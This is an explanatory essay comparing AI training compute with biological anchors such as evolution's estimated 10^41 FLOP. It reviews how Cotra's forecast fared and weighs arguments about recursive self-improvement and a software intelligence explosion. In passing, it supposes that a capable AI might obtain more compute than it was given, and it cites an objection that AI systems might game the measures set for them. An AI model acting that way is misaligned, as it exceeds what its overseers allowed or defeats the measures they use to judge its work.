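Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set capability records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows.

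Some models took more compute to train. Someone replying to backslashN noted that "most" allows for exceptions such as Anthropic's largest models, and guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution is fifteen orders of magnitude more than a 10^26 FLOP training run. On her figures, the nervous systems of the world's animals perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total, so they match that training run in ten seconds and Grok 4's in fifty seconds.

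Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4, a single training run would reach 10^41 FLOP around 2046, but limits on energy supply would almost certainly end that growth first. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s using 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules, or more than 100 million years of the world's current energy use.

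The gap is much smaller for narrower totals:

| Biological total | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain to age 32 (lifetime anchor) | 10^24 | −2 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^35 | 7.3 to 9.3 |
| All human brains since 190,000 BCE | 6 × 10^34 | 8.8 |
| Human line since the first neurons | 4 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^37 | 7.6 to 11.3 |
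| All animals since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^39 | 13.3 |
| All animals since the first neurons (evolution anchor) | 10^41 | 15 |

A training run already uses as much computation as a hundred human brains do while growing up. A model starts from random weights, whereas a baby's genes have already laid out its brain, so training does some of evolution's work as well as some of a lifetime's. Yet the compute it uses is far closer to a lifetime's than to evolution's.

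### Are the products comparable?

The gap matters because today's models are capable. By June 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take people hours, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure, partly because the tests have become too easy. METR, the evaluation group they work for, had compared models by the length of task they could complete in half of attempts. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that the old version of this test can barely measure the best models.

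People still give AI models much of their direction. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions in which people used its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Sessions with novices in the subject met the strictest test of success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or better knowledge of it. This is imperfect evidence about what models can do alone, since people may make decisions that a model could have made.

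Models also need far more text than people do. Training compute is roughly

6 × weights × tokens,

because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and four more to learn from. The reply to backslashN guesses that some of Anthropic's 2026 models use 450 billion weights at a time and saw 60 tokens for each. That makes 2.7 × 10^13 tokens and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits Kaplan's limit. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 1.5 × 10^8. The model would have read over 100,000 times as many, although the person would also have had eyes, hands and other people to learn from.

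So evolution and AI training have produced different things, but not different enough to explain a gap of fifteen orders of magnitude in compute. A model that does hours of skilled work on request is much closer to a person than to any other animal in Cotra's sum, at least in the kinds of work that people do on computers.

### What does the final run leave out?

Cotra's total for evolution includes every animal that died without descendants, but training compute covers only the final run and leaves out the failed experiments, abandoned models and earlier versions that led to it. The comparison therefore overstates how much compute evolution used relative to AI development.

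Spending gives a rough idea of the missing part. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, $40 billion buys 2 × 10^10 chip-hours, which perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. This is 300 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run, but it overstates the compute used for research because it includes the compute used to answer customers' requests. If spending grows fourfold every year, all the earlier years together add only a third.

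Even a very generous upper bound on the whole AI industry's compute falls far short of 10^41 FLOP. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the world had fifty times as many, or 100 million, and ran them all at full speed on AI research for a year, they would perform 3 × 10^30 FLOP. In practice, leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

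Training compute also leaves out the researchers' own thinking. If 10,000 people had each spent ten years of working days on the methods behind a model, their brains would have performed about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is several times the compute of the training run, but a tiny fraction of evolution's total.

### How much do models inherit?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large collection of data. He calls this process less interpretable than ordinary software design, which makes it a good example of search without understanding. But people wrote most of the text it trains on, and much of that text records what they had learned.

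The smallest addition to a model's compute for this inheritance would count only the time people spent writing. The 2.7 × 10^13 tokens are about 2 × 10^13 words. At 40 words a minute, typing them would take nearly a million years, during which a human brain would perform 3 × 10^28 FLOP. (Some of the text may be duplicated or written by other models, which would lower the figure.) But an engineering textbook relies on centuries of trials by people who didn't write any of it, so one could also add all the computation done since 190,000 BCE by human brains, which themselves came from evolution.

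| Added to the AI's side | AI's new total (FLOP) | Gap left (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^26 | 15 |
| A year of Anthropic's compute | 3 × 10^28 | 12.5 |
| Time spent typing the training text | 3 × 10^28 | 12.5 |
| A year of 100 million H100s | 3 × 10^30 | 10.5 |
| All human brains since 190,000 BCE | 6 × 10^34 | 6.2 |
| Animal evolution as well | 10^41 | 0 |

Counting experiments can't close the gap, but counting inheritance can close as much of it as one likes. The last row is hardly a fair comparison, though, because a person inherits the same things. Today's adult also depended on evolution for a brain and on culture for an education, and then used another 10^24 FLOP, while the model used up to 10^26. When all of this is counted, the model took slightly more computation than the person did.

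Gradient descent can turn a record of human thought into a capable mind with very little compute, but nobody has shown that it could produce a similar mind without that record. This doesn't matter to someone who has the text, but it limits what the gap of fifteen orders of magnitude can show about how hard intelligence is to find from scratch.

Models do learn some things by trial and error. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical scores for predicting text after pretraining, according to Radar Digital, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Radar Digital uses this to illustrate what reinforcement learning can add. However, the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned from human text, much as the last stretch of human evolution started from an ape.

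### How did Cotra's forecast turn out?

Cotra's 2020 report combined a range of guesses about how much compute a transformative model would need with a forecast of how fast developers would get it. Her resulting forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's retrospective, now puts the range of informed opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

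Alexander thinks most of her assumptions held. AI improved mainly through larger training runs, and companies built the data centres to support them. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added a little more compute.

Her serious mistake was about algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a company might measure it. If a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, then the methods have become about three times as efficient in a year.

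Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year. Alexander cites a figure of 200 per cent, which the forecaster John Crox took from Epoch AI's data. Forecasters multiply the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute". Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match one famous classifier halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something so broad. According to Alexander, later research found the reverse, with progress appearing slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious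 improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

A simplified version of her forecast shows why this mattered so much. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, crossing *D* orders of magnitude takes

*D* / log10(*g*) years.

Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, the dates are:

| Compute needed, with 2020 methods | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
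|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution anchor) | 2052 | 2037 |

In the middle row, correcting the growth rate makes the date ten years earlier. At Cotra's growth rate, the anchor would have to be wrong by five or six orders of magnitude to move the date that far. Real growth would not stay constant for decades, so the later dates are only illustrations.

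The choice of anchor also mattered less because Cotra averaged over several. The middle ones started from the size of the human brain and differed in whether a model would have to act for seconds, weeks or years before it learned whether it had done well. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized model that gets feedback after hours to days would barely change the forecast. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model and got a forecast of 2030.

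Two critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and that Cotra had based one of them on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, pointed out that the model used a single fixed rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range, which made it overconfident. The model's probability for dates as early as today's median was less than 10 per cent.

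The rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. That matches Cotra's number, but the paper counts other gains separately, such as methods that let models handle long texts. Those gains also made models more capable, so Cotra's forecast would have been too slow even if she was right about the core algorithm.

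Kaplan's disclosure suggests that better methods have contributed even more to AI progress than Alexander's figures imply. Growth from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^26 in six years is only 2.6-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Crox's figures. If models reached the same abilities with less compute than people thought, their methods must have improved more.

None of this tests the evolution anchor. Even if a sixfold yearly gain had continued since 2020, a 10^26 FLOP training run today would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, more than ten orders of magnitude below the anchor. The forecast failed because the usefulness of compute grew faster than Cotra expected, and it would have failed in the same way if evolution had used a thousand times less compute.

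### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. According to Alexander's retrospective, he did not trust the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as building an aeroplane was impossible in 1900 and possible in 1920. On this view, even if the estimate of operations in animals' brains is correct, there is no reason to expect a machine that works differently to need the same number.

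He also argued that the forecast was too late. If existing methods could succeed, they might do so long before 2050, and if they were going to take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner.

The argument about dates has held up well, but the prediction of a new method has not so far. Alexander sees only one sharp change since 2020, around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He doesn't think it was the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind, and it is hard to call it one because reasoning models are still neural networks trained to predict text.

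But that change was larger than a measure of pretraining would suggest. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text from a fixed collection after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, an early reasoning model, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149), according to Radar Digital.

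However, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that improvement in the finished models' test scores has not sped up to match, and researchers don't agree on why. The acceleration could be partly an artefact of the collection of text used for the measure, which OpenAI acknowledges is small.

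Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the figures, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This is the best remaining part of his objection. Developers can predict fairly well how much additional compute will lower a model's loss, but they can't derive from the loss what the model will be able to do. A biological anchor instead assumes that a similar amount of computation will produce similar abilities. The lifetime anchor is the only one that developers have clearly passed. A training run with a hundred lifetimes' worth of compute has produced a model that reads far more than any person could, but its user still has to do most of the planning.

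## Does the cost support scepticism about rapid AI self-improvement?

Evolution's success suggests that AI systems could improve themselves without understanding how they work:

1. Natural selection produced human-level intelligence.
2. It understood nothing about intelligence.
3. So a search can produce human-level intelligence without understanding it.
4. AI developers, or their AI systems, can get enough compute for such a search.
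5. So a lack of understanding will not stop AI from improving itself.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The fourth carries the weight, and evolution gives it no support, because nobody can supply 10^41 FLOP.

The cost of evolution suggests the opposite conclusion:

1. Natural selection used about 10^41 FLOP to produce human intelligence.
2. Any other search without understanding would need a similar amount.
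3. Nobody will have that much compute soon.
4. So rapid progress requires understanding.
5. Understanding gets harder to extend as it advances, which is the complexity brake.
6. So AI will not improve itself rapidly.

Allen and Greaves did not argue from evolution's compute, but this argument could support their view. It depends mostly on the second premise, which looks weak. Much of evolution's computation was wasted, and training by gradient descent with 10^26 FLOP has produced models that do hours of skilled work, although those models learned from human text.

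Even if the second premise were true, the argument would have a gap, because it uses the compute needed to reach human level to draw a conclusion about going further. The compute evolution used is an upper bound on the minimum needed to find a human-level mind, unless Earth was lucky, but it doesn't show how much a better mind would take. Suppose the most efficient search for a human-level mind takes 10^30 FLOP, and a mind twice as capable takes either 10^31 or 10^60. Evolution would have used 10^41 in both cases, because it never produced the more capable mind. Sceptics therefore need another reason to think that improvement gets harder above human level.

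### Why might improvement get harder?

Allen and Greaves relied on the history of science. In the passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they describe progress in neuroscience as irregular, with sudden, unpredictable insights between long periods of slow work. Faster computers do not make the timing of such insights predictable. AI Impacts lists some of Allen and Greaves's examples, such as the discovery that the brain can rewire itself.

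Today's models are strong evidence against their premise that the software requires a deep understanding of cognition, because the models work and nobody has such an understanding. But the brake could still apply to AI research itself. Lambert (2026) names the brake and applies it this way in *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is speeding up AI research, but expects more of the effort to be wasted as companies add agents and compute.

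François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his most direct argument, that none of the billions of people who have lived has, on their own, designed an intelligence greater than their own. This counts every life as a failed attempt, but hardly any of those people tried, and nearly all of them lived before computers existed. Someone using the same argument in 1900 would have wrongly concluded that people could not design a nuclear reactor.

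Chollet makes a better argument in his summary of the essay, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He says that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools and culture, and that people's surroundings limit what they can achieve more than their brains do. On this view, civilisation has long been a self-improving system, without an intelligence explosion. The evidence on cultural evolution supports much of this. However, civilisation has improved its knowledge and tools while human brains stayed nearly the same. An AI that improved its own learning would be changing its equivalent of the brain, which people could not do.

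In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more generally that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. His reasons for doubt include that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that more computing power may increase intelligence less than proportionally.

Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. There had been about 21 doublings since then, so each one took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If each doubling had made researchers 20 per cent more productive, progress would have sped up without any new staff. Thorstad is right that defenders of rapid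 self-improvement need to show that returns are high enough, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself rule out acceleration.

### Naam's 70 per cent successor

The technology writer Ramez Naam quantified the problem in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) calls both posts excellent but disagrees with them, arguing that nobody knows the relevant probabilities precisely enough.

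In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes Naam's argument that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Naam compared it to simulating molecules, which is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Even the fastest methods take four times as much work when the problem doubles in size. If designing intelligence is like that, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

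The figure comes from assuming that a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of work to design, and that a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can do one unit of work, an AI with an intelligence of 2 can do two. That is enough to design a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of the AI's own.

But on these assumptions the team could never have built the AI, because one unit of work produces only a mind of intelligence 1. Naam's second post assumes instead that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can create a mind with an intelligence of 2, which takes four units. Each successor then has an intelligence of

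2√*I*,

where *I* is its designer's intelligence. The sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, getting ever closer to 4. Every AI is better than its designer, but the gains shrink. A reader of Naam's blog put several kinds of difficulty into a spreadsheet, and Naam reported that almost any non-linear difficulty prevented a runaway.

Gwern points out that no AI would have to accept a worse successor, because it could copy itself using very few resources. The levelling-off also depends on giving every generation the same amount of computation, and a capable AI might obtain more. An intelligence explosion also does not have to continue forever to matter. If improvement stopped at four times the ability of the original team, the result would still be far beyond human level.

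Copying is a more serious problem for the model than it first appears. Suppose each AI starts from its predecessor's design and only has to do the extra work. The AI with an intelligence of 2 already has a design that represents four units of work. It can add another eight, which makes 12, so its successor has an intelligence of √12, or about 3.5. The next two reach 5.1 and 6.8. Intelligence now rises steadily, without levelling off or exploding. Natural selection also built on what it had, which is why the last step from apes took so few lifetimes. The square law can therefore produce decline, a plateau or steady growth, depending on how much earlier work each designer inherits.

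### How should anyone measure the returns?

Chess seems to show diminishing returns. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, notes that chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post raises the possibility that designing better machines might also show diminishing returns.

But chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Gwern compares Komodo, a leading program in 2016 with a rating of 3358, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. With that lead, Komodo would win about 94 per cent of individual games and, if no game is drawn, 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

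So the same history shows weak returns on one scale and strong ones on another. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much a better AI speeds up the next improvement, and neither ratings nor odds of winning provide that.

### What do the genome and the human brain suggest?

Kurzweil, whose forecast Allen and Greaves had attacked, replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that evolution could not have refined every circuit of the brain separately, because the genome is far too small to describe them all. He puts the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, which he says makes the brain's design about a billion times simpler than the brain itself.

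Kurzweil is right that the genome cannot list the brain's connections, and this is a good answer to the claim that each circuit has its own evolved design. His figure limits how much there is to discover, but a small design can still be hard to find or understand. Even 30 million bytes is 240 million bits, which can be set in 2^240,000,000 ways. The program that trains a language model is also short compared with the trained network, and reading the program doesn't reveal how the network solves a problem.

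In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement a mind gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He took human evolution as one of the best sources of evidence. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Larger brains needed more food and made birth more dangerous, so selection would have stopped favouring them if the extra ability had not outweighed these disadvantages. Yudkowsky saw no sign that each increase required much more selection than the last, and concluded that returns were not diminishing steeply on the way from apes to humans. These increases happened without any hominid using its intelligence to design the next brain, but an AI could use its intelligence this way.

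This is better evidence about returns than the 10^41 FLOP total, because it concerns a sequence of improvements rather than a single result. However, a larger brain might have become more valuable because there was more culture to learn, even if its design was no better. Selection also favours animals that are cleverer than their rivals, so a small advantage can remain useful even when it achieves little in absolute terms. The sequence also stops at human level, and brains stopped growing long before people built computers. That might be because larger brains need more food and make birth harder, which are limits an AI doesn't face, or because further growth had stopped helping.

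Gwern uses a wider range of animals and reaches a more modest conclusion. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but hardly anyone would call it 284 times as clever. A person has 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Gwern thinks each additional neuron brought a smaller gain, yet the total was enough for people to reach the moon and drive other species extinct. If that's right, diminishing returns can still lead to enormous changes, though not necessarily quick ones.

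### When would AI research accelerate?

A software intelligence explosion is rapid improvement in AI from better algorithms alone, without new chips or data centres. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, explains that it would be faster and harder to govern than one that needed new factories.

A simple model shows when it could happen. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time it makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The time it takes is therefore multiplied by

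2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and a colleague had earlier estimated about 0.8 for a chess program. The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling takes six months:

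| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 6, 17, 48, 136 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 6, 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 |

Davidson and Houlden's full model also allowed for limits on how efficient software can become, and its central case is a large but limited acceleration. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

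The growth in the bottom row of the table also can't continue for long, because its tenth doubling would take two days, less than it takes to train a large model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that truly runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because the time for each round of improvement would have to shrink towards zero.

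Naam now argues from measurements instead of the square law. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. At the current strength, for example, a 10 per cent improvement would lead to a further improvement of 1 or 2 per cent, then to an even smaller one, and all the rounds together would add up to only 11 to 12.5 per cent. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

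He also saw no sign of a runaway acceleration in September 2026. Two months later, METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated that the past year's gains in Anthropic's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and that it attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. This is evidence that the feedback already matters, but it doesn't show that the feedback could sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

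### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

The table above leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Evolution is a useful guide because nearly all its computation went into testing designs rather than producing them. If AI research is also trial and error, a million extra researchers will not help much if they have to share the same chips.

A company with 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year, the generous estimate for Anthropic's compute use, could run 300 experiments a year at 10^26 FLOP each, or 30,000 at 10^24. Better researchers cannot increase the company's compute, but they can choose better experiments. If one idea in 100 works, 300 experiments give three successes, and better judgement that raised the rate to one in ten would give 30. In this example, judgement could speed up progress by up to 100 times, at which point every experiment would succeed. Evolution provides little evidence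 about how large that gain could be, because no animal ever used its intelligence to choose a mutation.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is well above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, compute limits progress however many researchers there are. The table assumes a fixed amount of compute, with researchers and compute equally important at the start:

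| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times as many researchers | Progress with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let automated researchers speed up progress enormously. A second model, which accounted for experiments on leading AI models needing more compute as those models grow, gave an elasticity of about zero. Data from four companies over ten years is not enough to choose between the two estimates.

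The choice depends on whether small experiments are good enough. According to Forethought's podcast, some breakthroughs, such as the Transformer, are worthwhile only at large scale, which is a problem for AI researchers with little compute for experiments. The same problem arose with optimisers tested on small models in the search that found Lion. But if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, which eases the compute shortage.

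Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, cites figures from OpenAI that suggest a serious bottleneck. Token use per researcher at the company grew 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of token use raised the number of experiments by about 7 per cent. But counting experiments doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones. Naam argues more broadly that running many AI agents in parallel helps them solve problems faster, but does much less to help them solve harder ones.

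METR (2026) reviews the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and the compute for training and running models. Its researchers find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much an increase in a model's abilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

### Does AI research have a good enough test?

Trial and error also needs a way to tell which trials succeeded. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu. She argues that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve without gaming them. Patel replies that AI research has many clear measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar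 video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

Patel and a Princeton student also tested what had driven past progress by comparing public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, spending tens of thousands of dollars or more on compute. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, and machine learning researchers could make these improvements without expertise in other subjects. If so, AI systems that are good at machine learning could do much of this work.

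The reply is stronger for pretraining than for the rest of development. It is easy to measure how well a model predicts unseen text, but models with similar scores can differ considerably in what they can do. Tests of video games or mathematics also cover only part of what a researcher would want from a more intelligent system. The problem Wu raises therefore limits what an automatic search can aim at, though it may not stop the search from making useful progress.

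### The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, says the two participants differ mainly in how much they believe in a software-only singularity. He defines this as a feedback loop in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. The loop would have to continue for many orders of magnitude, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this in the next three years.

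Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, and current weaknesses, such as how much data models need, to disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil is sceptical, but he does not expect slow progress. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu thought artificial general intelligence was three decades away. His median date for full automation is now 2040. He and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not very far apart, and that even Erdil's is high enough to require a serious plan.
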